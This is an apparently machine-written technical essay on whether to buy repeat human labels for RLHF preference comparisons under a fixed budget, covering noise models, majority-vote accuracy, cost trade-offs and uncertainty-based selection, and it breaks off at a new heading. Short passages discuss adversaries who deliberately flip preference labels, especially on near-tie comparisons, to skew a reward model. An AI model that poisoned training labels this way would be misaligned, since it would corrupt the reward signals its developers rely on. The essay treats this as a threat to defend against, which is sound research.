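# Adaptive repeated labeling of preference data under a fixed annotation budget

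## Comparisons, wrong labels and what a second opinion buys

Developers of AI assistants rely on preference data, which they collect by having people read two responses to the same prompt and label the better one. These comparisons train a reward model, which scores responses, and the developer then trains the assistant to produce responses that score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some of the labels are wrong. A team with a fixed budget can buy one label each for as many comparisons as it can afford (single labeling), or several labels each for fewer comparisons (repeated labeling). In adaptive repeated labeling, a compromise between the two, the team looks at the labels as they come in and buys extra ones only for comparisons where they are likely to matter.

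Most of the theory comes from crowdsourced classification, in which workers sort items such as images or web pages into categories. These items usually have a right answer. It is less clear whether a comparison of two essays has one, and this affects how well the theory applies to preference data.

### From comparisons to scores

Nobody supplies a reward model with true scores. Training has only the labels to go on, so it needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, which makes the probability of a choice depend on the gap between two scores:

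$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma(r(a) - r(b)), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 0.85 gives about 0.7, and a gap of 2.2 gives about 0.9. Training then adjusts the scores to make the observed labels probable. For each comparison, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, write the loss as

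$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

The loss is small when the chosen response is already well ahead and large when it is behind. A wrong label swaps the chosen and rejected responses. If the model puts the better response ahead by 2.2, the slope of the loss has size 0.1 for a correct label, which widens the gap, and 0.9 for a wrong label, which narrows it. If one in ten labels on such comparisons is wrong, these effects cancel and the gap stays at 2.2 instead of growing.

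Scattered wrong labels tend to shrink the score gaps before they reverse them. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured this by randomly swapping a growing share of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the average score gap in the smaller of two reward models, and swapping 32.6% halved it in the larger one. A team that tracks only the standard accuracy measure (how often the model ranks a pair correctly) can miss a lot of this damage, because accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped.

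### Three ways for a label to be wrong

Random error is the simplest source of wrong labels. It occurs when an annotator misreports a preference or never forms one. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, model users who click through comparisons in a chat product. If a share s of the population prefers the first response, a user picks it with probability 1/2 + η(s − 1/2), where η is the user's attentiveness. This probability is s when η = 1 and 1/2 when η = 0.

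One way to measure random error is to ask the same person twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers and picked the same side 68.0% of the time. The rate was 58.6% for preferences they had first called slight and 73.9% for strong ones. Suppose each person has a fixed view and reports it correctly with probability p, independently each time. Two answers then match with probability p² + (1 − p)², so a match rate of 0.68 gives p = 0.8, or one error in every five answers. This estimate is rough because there were only ten participants, some may have changed their minds, and a second answer of "about the same" counted as a mismatch.

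Annotators can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual annotations behind two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators preferred opposite responses on 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons, leaving out cases where everyone's preference was slight. The researchers read samples of these and found that length was the most common cause, at 38% and 44% respectively. Vague prompts accounted for 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses, which some annotators may have missed or weighed differently, played a part in only 14% and 24% (one comparison can have several causes). More votes on a comparison with real disagreement measure the split more precisely but don't remove it.

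Deliberate flipping is reporting the opposite of the honest answer in order to change the model. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses a standard formal version, in which an adversary sees each clean label and chooses whether to flip it, up to C flips in total. Unlike a careless annotator, the adversary can choose the flips that do the most harm. The learner gets one label per query in this setup, so it cannot expose a flip by asking again. Repeated labels could expose one, provided the adversary does not also control the other answers.

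The extra label should come from a different annotator, because asking the original annotator to confirm a label is a weak check. In another experiment, Wu showed 50 annotators the response they had rejected, presented it as the one they had chosen, and asked them to justify the choice. They did not notice the switch in 91% of 200 trials.

### How often annotators agree

Recent measurements of agreement between annotators range from about half to about four fifths. *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data, is near the top of that range, with human annotators agreeing more often than the usual 60–75%. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional work, had experts from the relevant occupation compare finished deliverables. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had people judge which of two arguments was more persuasive, one of the most subjective kinds of comparison. Jha (2026), in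 *Whose Gold?*, compared the labels that the two experts gave each MultiPref comparison.

| Source | Whose answers | Agreement | p, if random error were the whole story |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TaP* | Annotators, 300 comparisons | near 80% | 0.89 |
| *GDPval* | Occupational experts | 71% | 0.82 |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Same person, three days apart | 68.0% | 0.80 |
| Wu | New raters against existing HH-RLHF labels | 56.1% | 0.67 |
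| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Judges of persuasiveness | 56.0% | 0.67 |
| Jha | Two experts, with ties as a possible answer | 49.9% | – |

The last column uses the same two-answer calculation as before, which is somewhat unreliable. It makes people look more careless than they are when their tastes differ, and more accurate than they are when they share a mistake.

Some datasets report much higher agreement after filtering their labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.890. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as the maximum, and the weighted form penalizes large disagreements more. The team collected three to five labels per comparison, kept the three that agreed best, and dropped comparisons where those three were still far apart. They report 0.878 for the preceding dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, after the same kind of filtering.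 Zhang and colleagues got 0.389 on unfiltered HelpSteer2 annotations and 0.268 on MultiPref. Filtering may not explain the whole difference, since Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from separate ratings of the two responses. The unfiltered figures are still the better basis for a budget, because a team also pays for the labels it later discards.

Estimates of the share of wrong labels may also count differences in taste as errors. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share at 38.97% for HH-RLHF, and *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) cites a range of 20–40% for open datasets. The original HH-RLHF annotators and Anthropic's researchers agreed only 63% of the time, so differences in taste could easily account for much of the 38.97%.

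### What extra votes buy

Set taste aside for a moment and suppose that each comparison has one right answer, which every annotator finds with probability p, independently of the others. A majority of three is right if all three are right, or if exactly two are:

$$q = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

At p = 0.7 that is 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784. For any odd number of votes, 2N + 1, the same counting gives the formula in Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, the paper that set out the economics of repeated labeling for classification:

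$$q = \sum_{i=0}^{N} \binom{2N+1}{i}\, p^{\,2N+1-i}(1-p)^i$$

Here i counts the wrong votes, which must stay in the minority.

| Accuracy of one label (p) | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.352 | 0.317 |
| 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.593 |
| 0.70 | 0.784 | 0.837 |
| 0.90 | 0.972 | 0.991 |

Going from one vote to three changes accuracy by p(1 − p)(2p − 1). The change is zero at p = 0.5, where votes carry no information, and at p = 1, where every vote is already correct. The gain peaks at just under 0.1 when p is about 0.79. Below p = 0.5 the change is negative, because each vote is more likely to be wrong than right, so adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

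Carelessness alone can't push p below 0.5, because inattention in Cai and Li's formula only moves an annotator toward random guessing. For p to fall below 0.5, annotators must share an error, such as preferring the longer response when it is worse, or include enough flippers to win the vote. Shared leanings do appear in real data. Jha examined 2,885 MultiPref comparisons in which the two experts agreed with each other and the two ordinary crowdworkers agreed with each other, and found that the two pairs chose opposite winners in 9.2% of them. If those comparisons have a right answer, one pair was unanimously wrong, and a third vote from the same pool would probably not have helped. The formula assumes that votes are independent, so its figures are optimistic for votes from a single pool.

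A second label does not improve accuracy on its own. If each label is independently correct with probability p and a coin toss breaks ties, two labels give the right answer with probability p² + p(1 − p), which equals p. The second label does help identify which comparisons are uncertain. At p = 0.7, the two labels agree 58% of the time, and when they agree they are right with probability 0.845. When they disagree, either answer is equally likely to be right. One of the simplest adaptive policies is therefore to buy a third label only after a disagreement. This gives the same 0.784 accuracy as a majority vote of three, but uses an average of 2.42 labels per comparison instead of 3.

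### Keeping the split

A majority vote throws away the margin of victory. As *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) points out, voting to recover the truth presupposes that there is a truth to recover. The alternative is a soft label, which *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) defines as the fraction of annotators who prefer the first response. Call that share c and the score gap g. The loss becomes

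$$\ell = -c \log \sigma(g) - (1-c) \log \sigma(-g)$$

which is lowest when σ(g) = c. A vote of two to one asks for a gap of about 0.69. The corresponding hard label asks for a gap as wide as the model can make it.

Whether the majority label or the soft label is better depends on why the third annotator disagreed. If the annotator made a mistake, the soft label weakens a correct answer. If the annotator had a different preference, the majority label leaves out the view of a third of the people asked. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) aims to reproduce the observed shares, so it needs to keep that view. A malicious vote that loses two to one has no effect on the majority label but gets a third of the weight in the soft label.

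The evidence for soft labels is mixed. Sheng and colleagues ran simulations on 12 classification datasets with five labels per item. When single labels were right 60% of the time, keeping the votes did at least as well as a majority label on every dataset, and usually better. At 80%, the advantage disappeared. On preference data, Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on every individual annotation, which is nearly equivalent to using a soft label. On MultiPref comparisons with high agreement, the average probability that the model gave its preferred response fell from 0.79 to 0.67. However, the models became less confident across the board and still treated contested comparisons much like agreed ones. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) uses only single yes-or-no labels, but some developers have adopted soft targets anyway. *Command A* (2025),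 Cohere's report on its model of that name, describes a Bradley-Terry reward model whose targets come partly from the strength of human preferences, with 0.5 for gold-standard ties. In classification, *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) found that soft labels brought models closer to annotators on contested comments but further from them on unanimous ones, using Arabic comments rated for sexism.

### The budget

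All of this costs money that could have bought new comparisons. Sheng and colleagues write the total as

$$\text{total cost} = C_U \times \text{items} + C_L \times \text{labels}$$

where C_U is the cost of producing one unlabeled item and C_L the price of one label. With k labels on each of T items, and with the cost ratio ρ = C_U / C_L, the total is C_L × T × (ρ + k). Here is what a budget equal to the price of 12,000 labels buys at p = 0.7:

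| Labels per comparison | Accuracy of the majority | Comparisons if ρ = 0 | Comparisons if ρ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 12,000 | 3,000 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 2,400 | 1,500 |

Under a fixed budget, collecting three labels per comparison instead of one reduces the number of comparisons by two thirds if items are free, and by one third if an item costs three times as much as a label. Preference data is often close to the first case, because a model can write two responses cheaply while a person needs time to read them. Graders for *GDPval* needed over an hour per comparison. HelpSteer3-Preference took its prompts from existing public collections and its responses from models, and kept 40,476 comparisons with three labels each. With one label each, the same number of labels would have covered more than 121,000 comparisons. Whether that would have trained a better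 reward model depends on how much the model still gains from new comparisons.

### Why the informative comparisons need protecting

There is also a case for protecting informative comparisons first. Teams often choose comparisons for how much the model will learn from them, a practice that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, treats as sequential experimental design. Zhao and Jun favor near-ties, where the data so far don't show which response should score higher. A label on a comparison chosen this way moves the model further than an average label, so a malicious label there moves it further the wrong way, and an adversary who could flip only a few labels would want to flip these. Wu's results point in this direction. Swapping labels on the closest 30% of comparisons reversed the smaller model's preference on 40% of pairs, against 23% when the swaps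 were on the clearest 30%.

This evidence is not conclusive. Wu's experiment used deliberately swapped labels rather than annotators' own mistakes, and covered only one dataset. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) found that picking uncertain items also brings in more honest mistakes, since those items are harder to label. Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, simulated such mistakes on three small classification datasets. On only one of them did these mistakes reduce the benefit of uncertainty sampling more than randomly placed mistakes at the same average rate. When the number of wrong labels was held about equal, their position near the decision boundary did no consistent extra harm. Voting is also weakest on near-ties. If honest annotators are right only 55% of the time, three votes raise accuracy to just 57.5%, so the comparisons where correct labels matter most can also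 be the most expensive to label correctly.

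## Deciding whether to buy repeat labels at all

If producing a new comparison costs nothing, buying a second label for one comparison means giving up a first label on another. In the simplest version of this choice, every comparison gets the same number of labels. For a simple learner and random errors, the best number depends only on annotator accuracy p and the cost ratio ρ. For real models, it also depends on how easily the model memorizes wrong labels and how much data it already has.

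### How much a noisy label is worth

Write each answer as +1 or −1, and suppose a learner wants to know how well some feature of an item predicts the right answer. In preference data, the feature might be that the first response cites a source and the second doesn't. The learner averages the labels on all items with that feature. If the right answers average m, labels with accuracy q average (2q − 1)m, because each wrong label cancels a correct one. Dividing by 2q − 1 undoes the shrinkage but also magnifies the random scatter in the labels. When m is small, the variance of the resulting estimate from n items is about

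$$\frac{1}{n(2q-1)^2}$$

This means that n items with labels of accuracy q carry as much information as n(2q − 1)² items with perfect labels.

When each label is correct with probability p = 0.7, one label is worth 0.16 of a perfect label. A majority vote of three labels is correct with probability 0.784 and is worth 0.323 of a perfect label, or 0.108 per label. If items are free, single labeling is therefore better, since a budget of 12,000 labels is worth 1,920 perfect labels at one per item and about 1,290 at three per item.

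Labeling each item once can be the worse choice when items cost money. With k labels per item, the information per unit spent is (2q − 1)²/(ρ + k), where q is the accuracy of the item's combined label and ρ is the cost of an item divided by the cost of a label. If an item costs three times as much as a label, the same budget covers either 3,000 items with one label each, equivalent to 480 perfect labels, or 2,000 items with three labels each, equivalent to 645. The two options break even at a ρ of about 0.97, when producing an item costs about as much as labeling it once.

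| Accuracy of one label (p) | Information from one label | Information per label from three votes | Break-even ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.62 |
| 0.60 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.68 |
| 0.70 | 0.160 | 0.108 | 0.97 |
| 0.80 | 0.360 | 0.209 | 1.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.640 | 0.297 | 4.10 |

When items are free, buying three votes per item is worse than buying one label at every accuracy in this calculation, because three votes cost three times as much but carry at most 2.25 times the information. At p = 0.7, buying the third label only when the first two disagree lowers the break-even ρ from 0.97 to 0.40. Buying all three labels but giving unanimous votes more weight than split ones lowers it only to 0.52.

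The calculation assumes that each item has one right answer, that errors are independent and equally likely on every item, and that new items never run out. It also assumes that the feature only weakly predicts the answer. If the feature fully determines the answer, the break-even ρ at p = 0.7 falls to 0.33. The most important assumption is that the learner only takes averages and so can't memorize an individual wrong label, as many real models can.

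### Experiments with evenly spread repeats

Sheng and colleagues tested evenly spread repeat labels on real classification datasets, creating errors by flipping each true label with probability 1 − p. They call this policy round-robin because the next label always goes to the item with the fewest labels. They trained a decision tree, which splits items on one feature at a time and can fit small groups of items very closely.

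They first assumed that new items cost nothing to acquire. On a mushroom dataset, they compared adding labels to a fixed set of items with labeling new items once each, up to about 5,000 labels. At p = 0.6, starting from 100 items, repeat labels produced the more accurate model. At p = 0.8, starting from 50 items, labeling new items worked better, because 50 items were too few to learn the task well even after repeats had corrected nearly all of their labels. Other datasets gave similar results.

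Repeat labeling wins at p = 0.6, which contradicts the calculation above, where single labeling always wins when items are free. Sheng and colleagues explain this with learning curves, which plot a model's accuracy against the number of training items. A new item helps most where the curve is steep. Once the curve has flattened, better labels can help more by moving the model to a higher curve. The simple learner's errors keep averaging out as items arrive, so more items can always make up for noisy labels. A decision tree may keep fitting the wrong labels, and its curve can flatten early.

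*Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers* (Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues, 2010) extended this work with new runs on eight datasets. One run used the mushroom dataset, with free items and labels that were each correct with probability p = 0.6, and bought ten labels per item. A majority vote of ten such labels is right about 73% of the time, so by the simple calculation, repeated labeling yields roughly half as much information per label as single labeling. Repeated labeling still produced a much better model. However, single labeling ran out of items partway through, so we can't tell from this run how well it would have done with a larger supply.

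Repeats did better still when items cost money. Sheng and colleagues set ρ = 3 and p = 0.6 and bought five labels per item. Majority labels beat single labels on 11 of 12 datasets and tied on the other. The average advantage grew as they raised ρ from 1 to 5. Ipeirotis and colleagues saw the same pattern at ρ = 10 with twelve labels per item. At p = 0.8, repeats also became more attractive as ρ rose. (Both papers found that choosing which items get the extra labels works better than spreading them evenly.)

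For preference data, the results that assume free items matter most, because ρ is often close to zero. Expensive prompts, such as professional tasks written by specialists, would raise ρ.

### Flexibility, accuracy and budget

Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, tried to explain why repeat labels help in some cases and not in others. They treated items as free and used what they call j/k relabeling, which asks up to k annotators about an item and stops once j of them agree, where j is the smallest majority of k. The 2/3 rule, for example, is the familiar policy of buying a third label only when the first two disagree.

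The first experiments used 12 real datasets, simulated annotators with p = 0.55, and logistic regression, a linear model. Repeat labels helped on only five datasets, all of which had at least 100 features per item. The other seven had at most 60.

The number of features matters because a linear model with more features is more flexible. A standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of items that a type of model can label in every possible way. For a linear model, it is the number of features plus one. Lin and colleagues give the example of learning to identify senior citizens by age. A model that can only choose a cutoff age will get close to the right one despite some wrong labels, and labeling more people near the cutoff helps it more than relabeling the same people. A model that can treat every age separately will copy each wrong label.

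They made this more precise with a bound from learning theory. Leaving out logarithmic terms and constants, the number of items that guarantees an error of at most ε grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\text{VC dimension}}{\varepsilon^2 (2q-1)^2}$$

This contains the same (2q − 1)² as the simple calculation. Lin and colleagues solved the full bound numerically for a budget of 1,000 labels and found that the best number of votes per item rises with the VC dimension. At p = 0.9, repeated labeling gave the best guarantee for flexible models, while single labeling was best for inflexible ones. This is fairly weak evidence, because the expression above gives the same best number of votes at every VC dimension, so the effect comes entirely from the logarithmic terms. Lin and colleagues also note that the choice that minimizes an upper bound need not minimize the actual error.

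Their simulations are more convincing. They generated items from two overlapping groups, set p = 0.75, and used 500 labels. Logistic regression and support vector machines did best with single labels. More flexible models, namely decision trees, random forests and nearest-neighbor models, did better with repeats, and deeper trees benefited more than shallow ones. On the real datasets, repeats nearly always helped decision trees, but the trees were less accurate than logistic regression. This suggests that a team whose model fits wrong labels should try a less flexible model, or stronger limits on the current one, before paying for repeat labels.

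Repeat votes add little when annotators' accuracy, p, is close to 0.5. In simulations with trees, rules that allowed up to five or seven votes helped most at p = 0.65, and the 2/3 rule helped most somewhere between 0.65 and 0.75. Several of the agreement rates measured on preference data imply a p in or near this range, if random error explains all the disagreement.

A larger budget favored single labeling. Lin and colleagues trained decision trees on growing amounts of simulated data, and repeated labeling did better at first. Single labeling became better at about 4,000 labels when labeler accuracy p was 0.55, and at about 60,000 when p was 0.75. With enough items, the correct labels outweighed the wrong ones even for a fairly flexible model. The later crossover at p = 0.75 fits the finding that voting improves labels most when labeler accuracy is middling.

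This seems to conflict with Sheng and colleagues, who found that the advantage of repeats tended to grow with spending. Scale is probably part of the explanation. Their datasets held between about 1,000 and 8,600 items, and their budgets were mostly below 7,000 times the price of a label. Lin and colleagues could generate as many items as they needed, and they also capped their trees at a depth of ten, which limits memorization. A preference dataset with 100,000 labels has passed both of their crossover points, but a large neural network is far more flexible than a shallow tree, so the crossover for a reward model could be much lower or much higher.

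### Making single labels go further

Repeat labels are also useful for identifying careless annotators. The usual methods compare annotators who labeled the same items. With one label per item, there is nothing to compare, so these methods treat every annotator as perfect.

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, estimate how reliable annotators are without repeat labels. Their method first trains a model on the raw labels, then estimates each annotator's reliability from how often they agree with the model's predictions. For every item, it computes the probability of each possible answer, given the label and who supplied it. It then trains the model again with those probabilities as weights. Two rounds were enough for large gains. The method requires a record of who supplied each label, and each annotator has to label many items.

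They also proved a bound on the trained model's error. For a fixed total number of labels, with r labels on each item, the bound is proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{r}}{1-2\beta}$$

where β is the average probability that the method still gives to the wrong answer after seeing the votes. At p = 0.7, 1 − 2β is 0.16 with one label and 0.371 with three. The bound comes to 6.25 with one label and 4.67 with three, so it favors three. Labeling once gives the best bound when p is at least 0.825.

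That threshold is probably too cautious. In the simple calculation, the typical error grows with the square root of the noise penalty, while this bound uses the full penalty and so makes noise look more harmful. Khetan and colleagues found that labeling once was best at much lower accuracy. One of their experiments used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, with simulated annotators. A fifth of the annotators were always right and the rest guessed at random, so labels were right only 28% of the time. For a fixed number of labels, their method still did best with one label per image. A standard method, which could learn about annotators only from repeats, improved as labels per image rose from one to five.

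Single labels also beat repeated labels on ImageNet, with 1.2 million simulated labels, and on MS-COCO, with 35,000 real labels from crowdworkers. The MS-COCO result is especially useful because its errors were made by people. All three experiments used deep neural networks, so a flexible model doesn't always need repeats if the dataset is large and the training method allows for noise. The simulated results may be optimistic, though, because the simulated annotators were either perfect or guessing, which makes them easy to tell apart. A team whose annotators are all equally careless would gain little from trying to identify the better ones.

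### How a reward model pools labels

Most of this reasoning should carry over to preference data, because a reward model also learns from many comparisons at once. Suppose 1,000 comparisons each include one response that answers the question and one that dodges it, and 700 of the labels favor the answer. A model that learns only this difference will give answers a reward about 0.85 higher. It ranks the responses correctly even though 300 labels are wrong, because it learns from all 1,000 labels together.

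New comparisons can also link responses that nobody has compared directly. Labels comparing A with B and B with C give information about how A compares with C, while a second label on A and B adds no new link. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyzes how a reward model's learning speed depends on these links, which it calls connectivity, and on the score gaps between responses, which it calls margins. It studies datasets built by generating N responses to a prompt, picking the best, and pairing it with one of the others. A larger N widens the gaps but weakens the links, because responses in the middle of the range appear in fewer comparisons. The paper recommends a larger N when labels are scarce and a smaller N when generating responses is the bottleneck. Its theory assumes that whoever picks the best response never makes a mistake.

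Wider gaps could also make the labels more accurate. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) sets the probability of a correct label to σ(β × gap), where β here is the annotator's ability. With β = 1, a gap of 0.85 gives p = 0.7 and a gap of 2.2 gives p = 0.9. By the (2q − 1)² measure, one label on the clearer comparison is worth 0.64, about twice as much as three votes on the closer one. When responses are cheap to generate, producing more of them and choosing clearer pairs may therefore improve label accuracy more than asking again. However, the model may already rank the clearer pair correctly and so learn little from its label. The (2q − 1)² measure doesn't account for this because it covers only the label's reliability.

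Pooling works only between comparisons that have something in common. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) points out that preference data usually covers a small part of the possible prompts and responses, and that nothing in the data directly constrains the model elsewhere. A developer who then trains an assistant against the model can end up rewarding the responses it overrates. This is a reason to buy new comparisons, but it also means that a comparison unlike any other in the dataset depends heavily on its own label, so a second label is most useful there.

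Pooling labels also doesn't remove an error that many annotators share. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) trained a language model on classification tasks using a mixture of weak labels at $0.10 each and high-quality labels at $1 each. Buying only weak labels worked best with budgets of $64 or less, and buying only high-quality labels worked best above $1,024. This is the reverse of Lin and colleagues' result, in which larger budgets favored cheap single labels. The results probably differ because the weak labels came from a smaller language model, which tends to repeat the same kinds of mistakes, so buying more of them eventually stopped helping. Asking the same small model to label the examples again would not have fixed those mistakes either.

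### Evidence from preference data

The largest test of quality against quantity on preference data is *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025), from Skywork AI, a developer of open reward models. The team collected comparisons from more than 40 public sources and curated them with human and AI checks. In an early version with 16 million comparisons, adding 12 million uncurated ones did not improve on the starting model, while adding curated ones kept raising its scores. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 290,000 comparisons (1.8% of the 16 million), beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

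This shows that more data doesn't always make up for bad labels, but it is weak evidence for repeated labeling. The 12 million comparisons came from a pool that excluded comparisons with original human labels, and AI labels are more likely to share errors. Besides collecting second opinions, curation also discarded comparisons, reversed labels that the checkers considered wrong, and searched for new comparisons like the ones the model got wrong.

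A smaller experiment in the same paper separates some of these effects. Human annotators checked three similar sets of comparisons with different amounts of help, and Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on each set.

| What the annotators had | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| (Starting model, before this step) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and what a good response needs | 72.1 |
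| Also search engines, AI assistants and a strict checking procedure | 74.2 |

The first kind of check, which is closest to an ordinary repeat label, added only 0.4 points. Models trained on the three sets before any checking differed by up to 0.6 points, so this gain may be noise. The full procedure added 3.2 points. In a related test, Liu and colleagues had a group of language models vote repeatedly on each comparison without human guidance, which added just 0.1 points. For this dataset, giving annotators better information helped far more than simply having them check the labels again.

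None of these tests holds the budget fixed. The uncurated labels were free to download, while the human checks took time and money. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports simulations in which reward models made worse choices as the share of near-even comparisons rose from 10% to 80%. This result shows that ambiguous labels do harm, but it too leaves open whether removing the ambiguity helps more than adding comparisons.

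As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to train reward models on equal numbers of human labels while varying only the number of labels per comparison. Two recent budget studies, *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) and *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026), instead examine which pairs to label. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) comes closer, although it concerns search engines. With a fixed number of labels, marking one relevant passage for each of many queries gave better top results than marking up to four passages for fewer queries. But each extra label covered a new passage rather than giving a second opinion on the same one.

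MultiPref already has four labels for every comparison, so it could be used for a direct test. Zhang and colleagues trained models on its majority labels and on its individual labels, but both kinds used the same comparisons, so the results don't show whether repeat labels are better than new comparisons. *ResponseRank* (2025) randomly kept one of the four labels on each comparison, to imitate how developers usually collect preference data, and trained on subsets of different sizes. An equal-budget test would train one model on a single label from every comparison and another on all four labels from a random quarter of them, then score both on held-out comparisons with reliable labels. Repeating this at several dataset sizes would show whether reward models have a crossover like the one Lin and colleagues found. Until someone does this, single labeling is the better default for a large dataset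 of cheap comparisons, but the evidence for it comes mainly from image classification and simulations.

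## Picking items by how uncertain their labels are

Instead of spreading repeat labels evenly, a team can send extra votes to the items whose votes are most mixed. Sheng and colleagues tested this rule, using entropy to rank items. Entropy is highest for an even split and zero for a unanimous vote. They presented the result as a warning because, when labels were correct 60% of the time, the rule improved the labels faster than evenly spread votes at first but then fell behind.

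The rule fails because mixed votes don't always mean a doubtful answer. Suppose annotators who are right 60% of the time have cast 600 votes for one answer and 400 for the other. This is the expected split, and the majority is almost certainly right. Three identical votes from the same annotators show no disagreement, but they are wrong 23% of the time.

If each vote has a 60% chance of being right, an item that keeps receiving votes drifts toward a 60–40 split, so its votes stay mixed however many it gets. The rule therefore keeps picking mixed items and never picks unanimous ones. If every item starts with three votes, 6.4% of items start with three wrong ones, and they stay wrong because they never get more votes. Sheng and colleagues also tried a standard correction for small samples, which adds one imaginary vote to each side, but it turns 3–0 into 4–1, which is still much less mixed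 than 60–40.

### The chance that the majority is wrong

A better score estimates the probability that an item's majority label is wrong. Let θ be the chance that the next annotator calls the item positive. Sheng and colleagues begin by treating every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After a positive votes and b negative votes, θ follows a Beta distribution with parameters a + 1 and b + 1. If the positive votes are ahead, the label-uncertainty score is the probability that θ is nevertheless below 0.5:

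$$S_{LU} = P(\theta < 0.5) = \frac{1}{2^{\,a+b+1}} \sum_{j=a+1}^{a+b+1} \binom{a+b+1}{j}$$

This equals the chance of at least a + 1 heads in a + b + 1 tosses of a fair coin. For a 2–1 vote, that means at least three heads in four tosses, or 5/16. (The formula printed in the 2008 paper leaves out the + 1 in both parameters, although the text includes it. Without it, every unanimous item would score zero.)

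| Votes | Majority's share | Label-uncertainty score | Chance majority is wrong if p is known to be 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2–1 | 67% | 0.3125 | 0.40 |
| 3–0 | 100% | 0.0625 | 0.23 |
| 6–4 | 60% | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 600–400 | 60% | about 10⁻¹⁰ | practically 0 |

The last column assumes that every label has the same known accuracy p and that both answers are equally common. In that case only the majority's lead, d, matters:

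$$P(\text{majority wrong}) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{d}}$$

The label-uncertainty score is the same probability for a team that knows only that p lies between 0.5 and 1, with every value equally likely. When annotators are weak, the score therefore understates the chance that a unanimous vote is wrong. An item whose votes kept splitting 60–40 would rank above a 3–0 item until it had about 60 votes. If p is 0.6, the majority on the split item would by then have less than a 1% chance of being wrong, compared with 23% for the 3–0 item. A team with a good estimate of p would probably do better with the second formula, unless accuracy varies a lot between items.

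### When one answer is rare

The label-uncertainty score treats both answers as equally likely before any votes arrive. Ipeirotis and colleagues corrected this for datasets where one answer is rare. If π is the share of items that are truly positive, and at least as many votes are positive as negative, their estimate is

$$P(\text{positive}) = \left(1 + \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \cdot \frac{\big((a+b)!\big)^2}{(2a)!\,(2b)!}\right)^{-1}$$

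and the corrected score is one minus this probability. If only 10% of items are positive, three positive votes out of three get a score of 0.31, while three negative votes out of three get 0.006. The original score is 0.0625 for both. Since π is usually unknown, Ipeirotis and colleagues start with a guess, compute the probability for every item, take the average as the new π, and repeat.

The correction improved label quality on the two datasets where fewer than 8% of items were positive, but its effect on the trained models was mixed. Compared with the original score, the correction raised AUC (the probability that a model ranks a random positive item above a random negative one) from 0.674 to 0.685 on one dataset and lowered it from 0.889 to 0.875 on the other.

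Most preference datasets shouldn't need the correction. If the team randomizes the order of the two responses, each position should hold the better one about half the time. The correction could matter if a much stronger model always supplies the first response.

### Adding the model's opinion

These scores use only an item's own votes and ignore what similar items suggest about it. The model-uncertainty score does the reverse. The team trains several models on the current labels, averages their probabilities that the item is positive, and measures how close the average is to 0.5:

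$$S_{MU} = 0.5 - \left|\bar{P}(\text{positive}) - 0.5\right|$$

An average of 0.5 gives the maximum score of 0.5, and an average of 0.9 or 0.1 gives 0.1. Both the 2008 and 2010 papers used a random forest of ten decision trees. Used alone, the score can waste money on an item that the models find hard but that already has a dozen identical votes. The combined score avoids this by taking the geometric mean:

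$$S_{LMU} = \sqrt{S_{LU} \cdot S_{MU}}$$

A 2–1 item on which the models average 0.9 and a 3–0 item on which they average 0.5 both have a combined score of 0.18. A 2–1 item on which the models average 0.5 scores 0.40, so it ranks ahead of both. The square root doesn't affect the order, so a team can skip it and just multiply the two scores.

### Why a model can find errors in its own training data

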